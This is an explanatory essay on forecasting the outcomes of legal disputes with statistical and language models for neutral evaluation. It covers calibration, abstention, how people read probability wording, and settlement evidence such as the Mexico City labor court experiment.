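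For the Supreme Court, Stiglitz trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1, on briefs, oral arguments and votes from 2010 onwards and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. It predicted 82% of the cases correctly, compared with 76% for the human crowd in the FantasySCOTUS prediction contest and 73% for always guessing "reverse". The model's lead over that guess was about five cases. Stiglitz also reran the 2017 model on the same term, using only facts available at oral argument, and it scored 73%.

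A test on the following term comes closest to using general-purpose models to forecast undecided cases. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued that term. All four models were released before the Court had decided any of those cases. The models were surprisingly accurate in some respects, but much of their accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment. They predicted ideological splits too often, particularly in politically charged cases that the Court then resolved on narrow technical grounds. A fairer comparison would therefore be with a program that always predicts that each justice will vote with their usual allies.

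Tamura's study instead tests how well models predict whether a dispute will settle, using 10,307 complaints against Japanese banks, insurers and securities firms. The models' overall F1 scores, which combine how many of the settlements a model finds with how often its settlement predictions are right, were between 0.70 and 0.75. Since 47% of the disputes settled, always predicting settlement would score about 0.64. In banking, where 63% settled, the same approach would score about 0.77, higher than any of the models. Even a perfect settlement forecast would not show a claimant who would win if the talks failed.

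None of these tests gives a current model the full papers from both sides of an ordinary commercial dispute before anyone has decided it, so the newest models might do considerably better than the table suggests. But for now, an evaluator has no good basis for claiming that its forecast is more than modestly better than the win rate for similar cases, except in the small share of disputes where the result is nearly certain.

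### Learning from the disputes that did not settle

The win rate for similar cases can also mislead, because it counts only decided cases and most disputes end before a decision. The decided cases are probably unusual, since parties who agree about the odds can nearly always settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the disputes left for the courts are therefore mostly close ones.

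Suppose 1,000 builders claim payment for extra work without having given written notice. In 900 of these disputes, there is no sign that the owner approved the work, and the builder would have a 5% chance of winning in court. Both sides can see this, so those builders drop their claims or settle for small sums. In the other 100, the builder has some evidence of approval, the two sides disagree about it, and the case goes to judgment. Builders win 50 of those. A model trained on the judgments would estimate that builders without written notice win half the time, although they would have won only 9.5% of the cases if all 1,000 had gone to judgment. It would forecast a 50% chance for a builder with no evidence of approval, whose actual chance is 5%.

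The error shrinks if the model can take the evidence of approval into account, because it then compares similar cases. It never disappears completely, because nobody observes how a court would have decided a case that settled. Lera and colleagues include settled cases by treating settlement as a third outcome, but a party can easily misread the result. Suppose the forecast is a 30% chance of winning, 20% of losing and 50% of settling. Of the cases that reach a decision, such claimants win 30 out of 50, or 60%. That is the figure to use in the settlement formulas, though a claimant may see only the 30% and think the case is weak. The data used by Lera and colleagues also counts some settlements as losses, because the court record shows only that the judge dismissed the case.

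The evidence on which disputes reach judgment is mixed. In Stiglitz's forecasts, the chances of reversal clustered a little above 50%, much as Priest and Klein would expect, though the Supreme Court also picks its own cases. In the ordinary courts that Lera and colleagues studied, the clearest cases often ended in a judgment too. Lera and colleagues suggest that many of these were never really contested, for instance because a respondent who was bound to lose did not reply. Such cases raise the claimants' win rate without showing how a contested case would go. Both parties before an evaluator usually contest the case, so it makes sense to exclude uncontested ones. Pawar and colleagues did this with the domain-name disputes, keeping only the 351 out of 3,681 in which the respondent had answered.

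### What a court will do and what the law requires

So far, a correct forecast has meant one that matches the court's decision. A language model that reasons through the law may instead be predicting which side ought to win. That side usually does win, but not always, because judges also respond to things that the law tells them to ignore.

In an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 US federal judges each decided an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that pointed to reversal. The researchers also described the commander as either remorseful or contemptuous of the court, which had no legal relevance. On average, the judges gave the precedent less weight than the law required and favored the remorseful commander. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same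 materials to GPT-4o, which followed the precedent and ignored the commander's character, as law students had done in an earlier study. Other models behaved largely the same way. In a working paper with the same main title, Posner and Saran (2025) had tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the human judges.

This is a single case, and models have improved since GPT-4o. But if an evaluator presents a strict legal answer as a forecast, it will tend to understate the chances of whichever side has the more sympathetic story. Here that is the builder, who did the work in good faith while the owner is relying on a technicality. A model that applies the notice clause strictly might give him a 10% chance of winning when judges rule for builders like him 35% of the time. If both sides believed the 10%, the builder would settle for too little and the owner would offer too little.

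Statistical models and text classifiers learn to predict what courts do, including when courts get the law wrong. If judges in some district favor landlords, a tenant who relies on an accurate forecast will accept less than the law entitles her to. Although it seems unfair for a neutral evaluator to pass this bias on, hiding the forecast doesn't protect her. If she hears only about her legal rights, she may turn down a decent offer and then lose.

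A neutral evaluation is meant to forecast the decision, so its number should be a prediction. The legal analysis should appear next to that number, clearly labeled. A simulated decision like the AAA's mixes the two, because it reads as a ruling on the law while its user wants to know the odds. The evaluator should tell the builder that he loses on a strict reading of the contract, that judges sometimes excuse missing notice when the owner approved the work, and that the 35% takes this into account.

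## How to state a forecast and its uncertainty

Nobody can tell from one case whether a 35% forecast for the builder was right, because someone with a 35% chance still wins about a third of the time. To test an evaluator, someone has to compare many of its forecasts with the results. The usual standard is calibration, which means that the forecasts match how often claimants win. For example, claimants should win about 35% of the claims that the evaluator puts at 35%. The parties depend on calibration because they put the percentage straight into the settlement formulas.

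### Ranking cases and getting the odds right

Suppose two evaluators forecast the same ten claims and agree on which five are stronger. The cautious evaluator gives the stronger claims 60% and the weaker ones 40%, while the bold evaluator gives them 90% and 10%.

| Number of claims | Result | Cautious forecast | Squared error per claim | Bold forecast | Squared error per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
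| 3 | Claimant won | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | Claimant lost | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 2 | Claimant won | 40% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 3 | Claimant lost | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Average over all 10** | | | **0.24** | | **0.33** |

The averages in the bottom row are Brier scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the formula as

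Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast as a decimal, and y is 1 if the claimant won and 0 if not. Lower is better. Giving every claim 50% would score 0.25, so the cautious evaluator does slightly better than that and the bold one does worse.

Expected calibration error measures the mismatch more directly. It groups similar forecasts, such as those from 50% to 60%, finds the gap between the average forecast and the share of wins in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its group. Claimants won three of the five claims that the cautious evaluator put at 60% and two of the five it put at 40%, so its calibration error is zero. The bold evaluator's forecasts are off by 30 percentage points in both groups, so its error is 0.30. However, an evaluator that gave all ten claims 50% would also score zero without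 showing which claims were stronger. The score also depends on where the groups begin and end, and a real check needs far more than ten claims.

A developer who reports only how well a system ranks cases would miss the difference between these two evaluators. They have the same AUC, 0.6 with ties counted as half, because stretching the forecasts doesn't change their order.

In the $100,000 dispute, the claimant starts at 80% and the respondent at 40%. Suppose the right figure is 60%, and each side moves halfway toward any forecast it hears. If both sides hear 90%, the case can still settle, but for about $15,000 more than if they had heard 60%. If only the claimant hears the forecast, 60% lowers the claimant's minimum from $65,000 to $55,000, which is the most the respondent will pay. A forecast of 90% raises that minimum to $70,000, and the dispute continues.

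Language models tend to be overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on questions from trivia to logic puzzles. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones, so their forecasts about contested disputes may be especially overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (December 2025) reported a test on 300 questions about real-world events. Only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than a constant forecast of 40%, the base rate, and only slightly.

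Newer models may do better, but buyers can't easily find out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer with enough past results can correct the figures without retraining the model. If claimants win 60% of the claims that a system puts at 90%, the system should report 60% for such claims.

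### How the wrong base rate spoils a forecast

Saka, who works at the company JudicialMind, tested both ranking and calibration on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to predict from the facts in each judgment whether the court had found a violation. It had found one in 89.8% of the cases. For the language models, Saka drew a sample of 200 cases, half with a violation and half without. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave each case an overall probability and scored each paragraph of the facts from 0 to 1. A word-counting program trained on 9,000 other cases also scored the paragraphs.

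The AUC was 0.83 for Opus, 0.85 for GPT-5.5 and 0.84 for the word counter. Saka then combined the paragraph scores using formulas that some legal AI developers promote as a way to sharpen predictions. This did not improve the ranking, and it raised the calibration error from 0.16 to 0.46 for Opus and from 0.21 to 0.46 for GPT-5.5.

Saka works through one case, about a man whose paternity claim the national courts had rejected as too late. Opus scored its nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97, all leaning toward a violation. One of the formulas then combined them as follows:

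1. It started from the base rate of 89.8%, which is odds of about 8.8 to 1 in favor of a violation.
2. It compared each paragraph with that base rate. A score of 0.70 is odds of only 2.3 to 1, so the formula treated the paragraph as evidence against a violation and multiplied the odds by 0.27.
3. Five of the nine paragraphs scored below 0.898 and lowered the odds. The other four raised them, but not by enough to make up for it.
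4. The final odds were about 0.14 to 1, or a 12% chance of a violation.

The court had found a violation. Opus's overall forecast was 70%, and a plain average of the nine scores gives 79%. The formula went wrong because it treated 0.898 as neutral, while Opus seems to have treated 0.5 as neutral, and it repeated this error for every paragraph. Using 0.5 throughout would not have fixed the formula, which would then have given odds of nearly 5 million to 1 because it counts overlapping paragraphs as independent evidence.

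Saka describes the general effect as a pull toward the more common result, but in this case the pull was toward the less common one. The same thing happened in a later run, where the same formula gave 96% of cases a probability of zero. The 0.16 for Opus alone also needs careful interpretation. If a model's 90% forecasts were exactly right for the court's real caseload, only about half of them would come true in a balanced sample, and the model would look badly overconfident. An evaluator should therefore take its base rate from disputes like the one in front of it, apply that rate only once, and check its calibration on the same mix of cases.

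### When to decline to give a number

Saka's more useful result is about which forecasts to trust. It relies on conformal prediction, which uses past cases to decide when a system is confident enough to answer. The developer looks up the probability the system gave to the true result in each past case, then finds a cutoff that, say, 90% of those probabilities reach. In a new case, the system lists every outcome whose probability reaches the cutoff. If there is only one, the system gives it as the answer. If there are two, the system abstains and sends the case to a human.

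As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the list will include the true result at least about 90% of the time. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because a list of both outcomes is always right. Saka's first version aimed for 95%, but its answers were right only 86% of the time in the cases the system kept.

Saka then set the cutoffs by the error rate among kept cases, with a margin for chance. This follows *Learn then Test* (2021), which describes how to choose a cutoff that will probably keep errors below a stated limit. The new version kept 14% of the cases and was right in 96.8% of them. Out of 1,000 cases, it would answer about 140, get four or five wrong, and send the other 860 to a human. This is an improvement, but always answering "violation" would be right 89.8% of the time with no human review. The test also used the word counter because the language models had processed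 only 200 cases. When the system predicted no violation, which is a win for the respondent, it exceeded its error limit in 46% of the repeated trials because it had too few such cases to learn from.

With the combining formulas, fewer of the language models' wrong answers got through, mainly because the system answered less often. Saka argues that this made abstention safer. Opus kept its answers for 51% of the balanced sample on its own and about 21% with the formulas. But Saka's figures imply that the error rate among the answers it kept rose from about 14% to about 22%.

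Calibration makes it much simpler to decide when to abstain. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) proves that if a calibrated system answers only when it is at least 90% confident, at least 90% of its answers will be right.

An evaluator shouldn't copy this rule, though. Saka's system had to answer yes or no, so a close case was a good reason to abstain. An evaluator can say that a claimant has a 55% chance of winning, and a claimant who believes it's 80% needs to hear that. The evaluator should decline to give a number when it has no good basis for one. Perhaps a new statute governs the dispute and nobody has checked the evaluator's forecasts on similar cases, or the same file produces 30% on one run and 70% on the next. It can still explain the strong and weak points of each side and name the documents that would make a forecast possible. It should apply the same test whichever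 side the number would favor, or the parties will start to read a refusal to forecast as bad news.

### How people read words, numbers and ranges

Lawyers often give the odds in words. Fore (2019), in *A Court Would Likely (60-75%) Find*, counted 13 legal writing guides that use "probably" and seven that use "likely", and notes that neither word has an accepted meaning. Balance Legal Capital, a litigation funder, asked lawyers and clients to put percentages on ten stock phrases. The 250 answers for "significant likelihood" ranged from below 25% to nearly 100% (Rothkopf, 2018, *Litigation Superforecasting Survey Results Part 1*). People who receive legal advice also read the phrases as more favorable than the lawyers who give it do, so a lawyer might mean 55% by "good prospects" while the client takes it to mean 73%. The survey was informal and the company wants lawyers to use percentages,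 but better studies have had similar results.

Defining words such as "likely" helps only if readers see the definition. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, in which "likely" officially means 55% to 80%. With no guide, readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. A link to a table of definitions raised the overlap to only 39%, and more than half of the people offered the link never clicked it. Putting the range in brackets after the word raised it to 66%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that numbers alone worked just as well as words with numbers.

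The wording of a forecast can also act as advice. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment on a new migraine treatment. Nearly all participants recommended the treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%. An evaluator's choice of phrase could similarly push the builder toward trial or settlement, even if the forecast stayed the same. Percentages are more neutral, but "a 35% chance of winning" still draws attention to winning. It is safer to give both sides' chances by saying that the builder would win 35 times in 100 and the owner 65.

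An AI evaluator may mean something different by a word like "possible" than the people reading it do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of likelihood. The models ranked the expressions as people do but put "possible" at about 51%, while people put it at about 37% on average. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found that the likelihood words models attach to their answers are an uneven guide to whether the answers are right. On one set of math problems, GPT-4o's words were a worse guide than chance. If an evaluator uses such words at all, it should settle on the number first and then take the word from a fixed table.

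Giving a numerical range may reduce the parties' trust in a forecast less than a vague statement of uncertainty would. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people short texts containing an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Adding a numerical range had no clear effect on trust in the estimate, but adding that it "could be somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust noticeably. In a second experiment, doubling the width of the range made little difference to how uncertain the estimate seemed. The experiments used estimates of present facts, not forecasts, but they suggest that a party may not notice how wide a range is unless the evaluator points it out. Teigen adds that people often treat every value inside a range as equally likely, so a range of awards should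 come with a best estimate.

Written reasons can help people catch a bad forecast. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions from the US law school entrance test, along with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong. The 20 people who also saw the AI's reasoning got 72.5% right, while the 20 who saw its probabilities got 47%. Even with the reasoning, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. In an earlier experiment with visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. The evaluator should still put its reasons next to the number, because they give each side something specific to dispute.

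### What to put in the statement

The builder can't decide what to accept from the 35% alone. *Expected Value of a Lawsuit*, a law-school handout, values a suit by multiplying the net payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. To do that, he also needs to know how much he might win, whether he could collect it, and what the case would cost in time and money. The evaluator could write:

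> In 100 disputes like this one, the builder would win about 35 and the owner about 65. If the builder wins, the award would probably be around $80,000, with about an 80% chance that it falls between $60,000 and $95,000. There is about a 10% chance that the builder could not collect the award, because the owner has other debts. A decision is about 14 months away, and each side would spend about $15,000 more before then. The forecast depends mainly on whether the judge believes that the owner approved the work on site, which is about an even chance. The builder's chance of winning is about 60% if the judge believes this and about 10% otherwise. In 200 earlier construction disputes, this evaluator gave the claimant a 30% to 40% chance of winning, and the claimant won 72 of them (36%).

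On these figures, the builder can expect 35% × 90% × $80,000 = $25,200 from the case, or $10,200 after costs. Multiplying his full $100,000 claim by 35% would have given $20,000 after costs, almost twice as much. The owner can expect to pay $25,200 plus $15,000 in costs, or $40,200. If both accept the forecast, any settlement between $10,200 and $40,200 is better for both than continuing the case, though a builder who can't wait 14 months for the money might accept less.

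Listing the parts separately lets each side correct the part it knows best. The owner might show that he can easily pay, which would raise the value of the claim. If the evaluator knows nothing about the owner's finances, it should say so, since leaving the line out amounts to assuming that the builder will collect in full. The line about the site conversation also shows the builder what evidence to look for. An email that settled the point in his favor would raise his chance to 60% and the value of his case to $28,200, so the email would be worth $18,000 to him.

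### Whether a percentage is too precise

Wintle and colleagues note that organizations often prefer words to numbers because they want to avoid false precision, and Fore observes that lawyers have long resisted putting numbers on their predictions. This reluctance has some basis, because the builder's dispute will be heard once, by one judge, and the result can't show whether 35% was a better forecast than 30% or 40%.

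But the builder still has to accept or refuse specific offers. If the owner offers $12,000, refusing makes financial sense only if the builder's chance of winning is above 37.5%. If the evaluator tells him only that he has a "fair chance", he has to estimate that chance himself, and he will probably be too optimistic.

People can also get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers next to its verbal forecasts from 2004 to 2011. Staff resisted at first, partly because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but they later accepted them and paid closer attention to the judgments behind them.

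The evaluator can also follow a principle Teigen cites, that an estimate should be only as precise as the evidence allows. That means saying 35% rather than 34.7%, and perhaps "about 35%, but anywhere from 25% to 45% would be reasonable". A range is less likely to be mistaken for a measurement. A single figure can also influence later offers, but that is a separate problem. At 25% to 45%, the builder's case is worth $3,000 to $17,400, so an offer of $20,000 is good anywhere in the range, while $10,000 is a close call. If the evidence can't narrow the range further than 10% to 80%, the objection is right and the evaluator should leave the number out.

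## What forecasts do to settlement

By the settlement arithmetic, if both sides believe a forecast, they should settle some disputes that they would otherwise continue. The economists Sadka, Seira and Woodruff tested this on live cases in the Mexico City Labor Court, where dismissed workers sue their former employers for severance pay. They reported the experiment in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, a 2018 working paper last revised in 2020. The 2024 journal version presents the experiment as the first experimental evidence from live court cases that better-informed parties end their disputes sooner.

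### The Mexico City experiment

Mexico has no unemployment insurance, so severance pay may be all a dismissed worker has to live on while looking for another job. The employer usually owes at least 90 days' wages. Most severance claims are small and legally simple, which should make them easy to settle, but only about 55% settled, compared with about 80% of similar disputes in the United States. Claims that didn't settle could take years. More than half of the workers who won a judgment collected nothing, because employers could move their assets or declare bankruptcy.

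When the researchers asked each side for its chance of winning, workers said 79% on average and employers' lawyers said 68%. These add up to 147%, although only one side can win. The researchers' statistical model gave the workers a 41% chance. Only 27% of workers knew that the legal minimum was 90 days' pay, and many couldn't say what their lawsuit asked for.

The model learned from several thousand finished cases, using facts from the worker's first filing, such as wages, length of service and weekly hours. It forecast how each new case would end, how long it would take and how much the worker would collect. A sample sheet from the first phase describes a worker who earned 350 pesos a day and whose legal minimum was about 44,110 pesos.

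| How the case ends | Chance | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 65.11% | 26,052 pesos |
| Judgment that pays the worker | 3.41% | 50,925 pesos |
| Any other ending | 31.48% | Nothing |

The sheet showed an expected recovery of 18,699 pesos, calculated by weighting each possible payment by its probability. But a worker deciding whether to accept an offer needs to know what happens without a settlement. Workers recovered money in only about one in ten of the cases that did not settle, so the average recovery in those cases was about 5,000 pesos. That figure may be too low, because the model was trained only on finished cases and many of the slowest were still open. It still estimates what the worker gives up by settling better than 18,699 pesos does. In the second phase, the researchers showed the expected settlement separately from what could happen without one, and gave workers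 and employers different sheets.

In each of the experiment's three phases, the researchers chose at random who would get a forecast. In the first two phases, an assistant spent about five minutes at the courthouse explaining the sheet to whoever had come. In the first phase, the assistant then offered to delay the hearing so that the parties could negotiate with a conciliator, one of the court's mediators. In the third phase, dismissed workers received a forecast before they had hired a lawyer or sued.

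| Phase | Sample | Settled without a forecast | Increase with a forecast | Increase when the worker was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2016) | 636 cases at any stage | 6% the same day | 5 points | 15.5 points |
| 2 (2016–17) | 1,096 cases at their first hearing | 16% the same day | 3.9 points | 14.1 points |
| 3 (2017–18) | 1,929 workers who had not sued | 39% within two months | 6.4 points | All were present |

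The overall increase in the second phase was not quite statistically significant, even at the 10% level. The larger effect with the worker present is also uncertain in each phase alone, but the first two phases together give fairly strong evidence for it (p = 0.01). The journal abstract's claim that the forecast nearly doubled settlement rates fits the first phase, where the rate rose from 6% to 11%, but not the second, where it rose by only about a quarter.

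A forecast might merely bring forward settlements that would have happened anyway, so the researchers checked the court's records about 42 months later. Among cases in which the worker had been present, those with a forecast were still about 9 percentage points more likely to have settled. Enrique Seira, one of the three economists, described the effect as constant over four years in *Bargaining through Agents Podcast Transcript* (2025), from the Oxford research center CSAE. The working paper's evidence is weaker than his description suggests, because a 9-point difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.16). A lasting effect seems likely, but the evidence for an immediate one is much better.

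The forecast changed beliefs only slightly. Workers in the third phase initially gave themselves an 89% chance of winning, and lowered that by an average of 6 points a few minutes after seeing the forecast. If their forecasts averaged about 33%, as in the second phase, they moved about a tenth of the way toward them. The $100,000 example assumed that each side moves halfway. If each moved only a tenth of the way toward the 55% forecast, they would not settle, because the claimant would still want $62,500 and the respondent would pay no more than $56,500. A forecast that moves people this little can settle only disputes in which the two sides were already close. Some workers moved much more than the average, though, because only 30% lowered their estimates. If nobody raised theirs, those 30% came down by about 20 points on average.

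To test whether attention alone made people settle, the researchers handed out a leaflet in one division of the court telling parties that they could resolve the conflict that day, with free help from a conciliator. The leaflet had no effect, which suggests that the content of the forecast mattered. But J-PAL's *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, a summary by a research network that helped fund the study, reports that asking another group in the first phase to sit down with a conciliator before the hearing raised same-day settlement by about 5 points, as much as the forecast did. Since the parties who received a forecast in that phase were also offered conciliation, the forecast may have worked partly by giving them a reason to talk.

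### Why the worker had to be there

Workers attended only 18% of the hearings. When the worker was absent, the forecast had almost no effect, although the worker's lawyer was nearly always there to receive it. If the lawyers had told their clients afterwards, more of these cases should have settled in the following months, but 42 months later they had settled no more often than similar cases without a forecast. Sadka and colleagues infer that the lawyers did not pass the forecast on. If some lawyers did, their clients apparently did not trust them enough to act on it.

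The lawyers had reasons to keep quiet. Private lawyers typically charged about $100 to file a case and took 30% of whatever the worker recovered. Both gained from a large award, but their risks differed. The typical lawyer in the survey had more than 30 open cases and could tolerate waiting or losing some of them. The worker had one case and often no income, so an early settlement might suit the worker but not the lawyer. The filing fee also rewarded lawyers for taking weak cases. Private lawyers claimed 86% more than public lawyers did for similar workers, yet recovered no more. After fees, workers lost money in about 40% of the cases that private lawyers filed.

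The forecast appeared to affect settlement only in cases with private lawyers, where it raised same-day settlement by about 20 percentage points if the worker was present. This fits the explanation, but only 132 cases had public lawyers, which is too few to show that public lawyers behaved better.

Workers who attend a hearing might be the ones who are already ready to settle. The researchers tested this using hearing times, which the court assigned at random. Workers were more likely to attend the earliest and latest hearings of the day, and using this pattern to adjust for who attended barely changed the result. About a third of the cases with no forecast and no worker present settled later, so a worker's absence did not mean the case couldn't settle. The inference about lawyers therefore seems sound, although some lawyers may have handed over the sheet without the five-minute explanation,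 and a page of percentages might not persuade anyone on its own.

An evaluator should therefore explain the forecast to the party in person, with the party's lawyer in the room. The San Francisco program already requires parties to attend with their lawyers. The experiment does not support bypassing the lawyer, because the workers who settled usually had a lawyer next to them who could object. A law firm can run a tool like the AAA's Simulator by itself, so the client may never hear the result.

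The experiment shows almost nothing about what happens when a respondent hears a forecast directly, because employers attended only 1.4% of the hearings. A company's lawyer could have reasons to keep a bad forecast from the manager who approves settlements, so the experiment would be worth repeating with those managers present.

The findings influenced Mexican law before the journal published them. Joyce Sadka told CSAE that she showed early results to the group drafting a labor reform and helped write the new procedure. Since 2019, the law has required workers and employers to try conciliation before a lawsuit, and the worker has to attend in person.

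### Who gained from the extra settlements

The working paper compares how all the cases from the first two phases had ended after about 42 months.

| Result | No forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 41.3% | 47.8% |
| Judge awarded the worker money | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Judge awarded the worker nothing | 26.9% | 19.6% |
| Worker dropped the case or it expired | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Still open | 11.9% | 13.1% |

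This table probably exaggerates how many workers received a settlement when they would otherwise have lost in court, because it pools the two phases. About 71% of the cases with a forecast came from the second phase, compared with 51% of the cases without one. Second-phase cases were at their first hearing, when settlement is more common, so the forecast group would probably have settled more often even without a forecast. The researchers' adjusted estimates are an increase of about 9 points when the worker was present and a decrease of about 2 points when the worker was absent. Because most workers were absent, the average across all cases is roughly zero. The argument for a lasting benefit therefore depends on the workers who heard the forecast themselves.

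For those workers, the researchers also compared the money received after private lawyers' fees. They discounted later payments at a rate of 50% a year, so 1,000 pesos in two years counts as about 444 pesos today. The forecast made no clear difference to the average amount, but it did make a difference on a scale that gives more weight to small sums. With a forecast, fewer workers ended up with nothing and fewer with a large award. Most workers probably did better, but some with strong cases may have settled for less than a judge would have given them.

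The comparison makes settlement look somewhat worse than it should, because it counts court awards as if employers had paid them in full. In the 17 cases where a worker won a judgment and collected something, the worker received 52% of the award on average.

The clearest sign that workers benefited comes from the third phase. Two months after receiving a forecast, workers were about 7 percentage points less likely to report that they had stopped paying for a basic service, such as electricity or water, for lack of money, and about 7 points less likely to have gone without money for food. J-PAL's 2020 account of the reform, *Information and mediation to improve labor courts*, also reports that workers received more valuable payouts and were happier, but the payout claim relied on an earlier comparison with historical cases. The revised working paper makes a better comparison, with similar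 cases that received no forecast, and finds no clear change in happiness.

Nobody appears to have measured whether employers gained. If they paid about the same on average and finished some cases sooner, they probably saved on legal fees. But an employer that paid a small settlement in a case it would have won may not think it gained.

### Human evaluators and mediators

Studies of human neutrals are less encouraging. RAND, a US research institute, examined pilot programs for mediation and early neutral evaluation in six federal trial courts. Its report, *An Evaluation of Mediation and Early Neutral Evaluation* (Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues, 1996), found no strong evidence that the programs changed how long cases took. The only statistically significant result was that cases sent to the programs were more likely to end with a payment.

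That one result resembles the change in Mexico City, where fewer workers ended up with nothing. It could mean that claimants with decent cases stopped giving up, or that respondents paid to get rid of weak claims. A payment alone doesn't show which happened, and the difference matters for an evaluator that is supposed to be neutral.

Several things could explain why a sheet of numbers worked in Mexico City when whole programs in the United States seemed to do little. Most US federal cases already ended without a trial, so the programs could prevent few trials, although they could still have led to earlier settlements. Many of the Mexican workers had never used a court and knew very little about their claims, so they had more to learn from a forecast. The RAND study also covered mediation, in which the neutral may give no opinion. Comparing cases sent to a program with other cases can't separate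 the effect of an evaluator's opinion from the effect of bringing everyone together for a day.

A randomized study of civil mediation in Minnesota also found that mediation didn't reduce the share of cases going to trial, according to a summary by the Resolution Systems Institute, a US organization that studies court dispute resolution. Parties could save money if they settled in mediation, but their costs often rose if they didn't. Mediation left lawyers and parties more satisfied, although their satisfaction depended heavily on the outcome. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor test of whether an evaluator is neutral.

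The effect of one program may not carry over to another. Wissler's *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases* reviews the research separately for small claims courts, ordinary trial courts and appeal courts, because the programs and the mediation differ between them. For the same reason, the results for dismissed workers in Mexico City may not apply to a builder and an owner with a long contract and experienced lawyers on both sides.

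The price of an evaluation matters because a failed session adds to the parties' costs. In the $100,000 dispute, the parties would save $30,000 between them by settling early. An evaluation that raises the chance of settlement by 5 percentage points therefore saves them $1,500 on average, and one that raises it by 15 points saves $4,500. A human evaluator who reads the papers and spends a day with both sides and their lawyers will usually cost more than $1,500, so an evaluation that adds only 5 points also has to be useful in other ways, such as narrowing the issues for trial. A statistical forecast costs very little once someone has built the model, so it can be worth giving even if it leads to only one more settlement in every twenty cases. This may be the best argument for having software do part of the job.

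### AI mediators and clients who consult AI

AI can also help people negotiate without forecasting anything. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) paid people to play a seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played a buyer who wanted a refund and believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey. Each side had posted a bad review of the other. The two could bargain over the refund, the reviews and apologies, and either could walk away after eight messages. The sellers were split roughly evenly between having no mediator, an untrained human mediator and an AI mediator that used two versions of GPT-5.

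| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58.0% |

Chance could easily produce these differences (p = 0.53). Reliably detecting a true difference of 7 points between the AI mediator and no mediator would take about 800 disputes in each group, so the experiment was far too small to show whether AI mediation helps people settle.

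It did find that sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator stepped in, while there was no clear change with a human mediator. The AI also suggested a trade, such as a refund in return for removing a review, at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, AI-mediated disputes seemed to produce more total value than human-mediated ones, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

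The AI and human mediators could both see how much each side valued each issue, which real parties often try to hide. The human mediators were crowd workers with a page of instructions, so the experiment does not show how the AI compares with a professional. Still, it suggests that an evaluator could do more than give a number. For example, the builder might accept less money if the owner paid this week, which a forecast of the judge's decision would not reveal.

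Many clients now consult AI before any neutral is involved. Robert (2026) reported on November 24 in the American Bar Association's magazine that more people are asking AI for legal guidance before they start working with a lawyer (*More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*). Lawyers told the legal news service Law360 that this is making cases harder to resolve. According to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, also from November, they complain that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, supplies wrong or irrelevant case law and leads clients to second-guess their lawyers more often.

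Raised expectations could easily undo an evaluator's work. If a chatbot persuades the claimant in the $100,000 dispute that the chance of winning is 80% after all, the parties lose the settlement range that the 55% forecast opened. The respondent may also be consulting a chatbot.

But these are complaints from lawyers, and nobody has compared clients who used AI with similar clients who did not. Lawyers probably remember the difficult clients best, and they are often overconfident themselves. Mexico City's experience also suggests that some clients should second-guess their lawyers. A worker whose lawyer was holding out for an award that would never come would have been better off with a good second opinion. The forecasts in Mexico City came from the results of similar cases, whereas a client who describes a grievance to a chatbot usually gives it one side of the story and no win rate for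 similar cases.

### Whether more settlement is better

The Mexico City researchers could not test whether a forecast's accuracy matters, because that would have meant giving some workers false numbers. The leaflet shows that parties needed more than a reminder that they could settle, but they may not have needed a correct forecast, since a wrong one can also create a range of settlements that both sides would accept.

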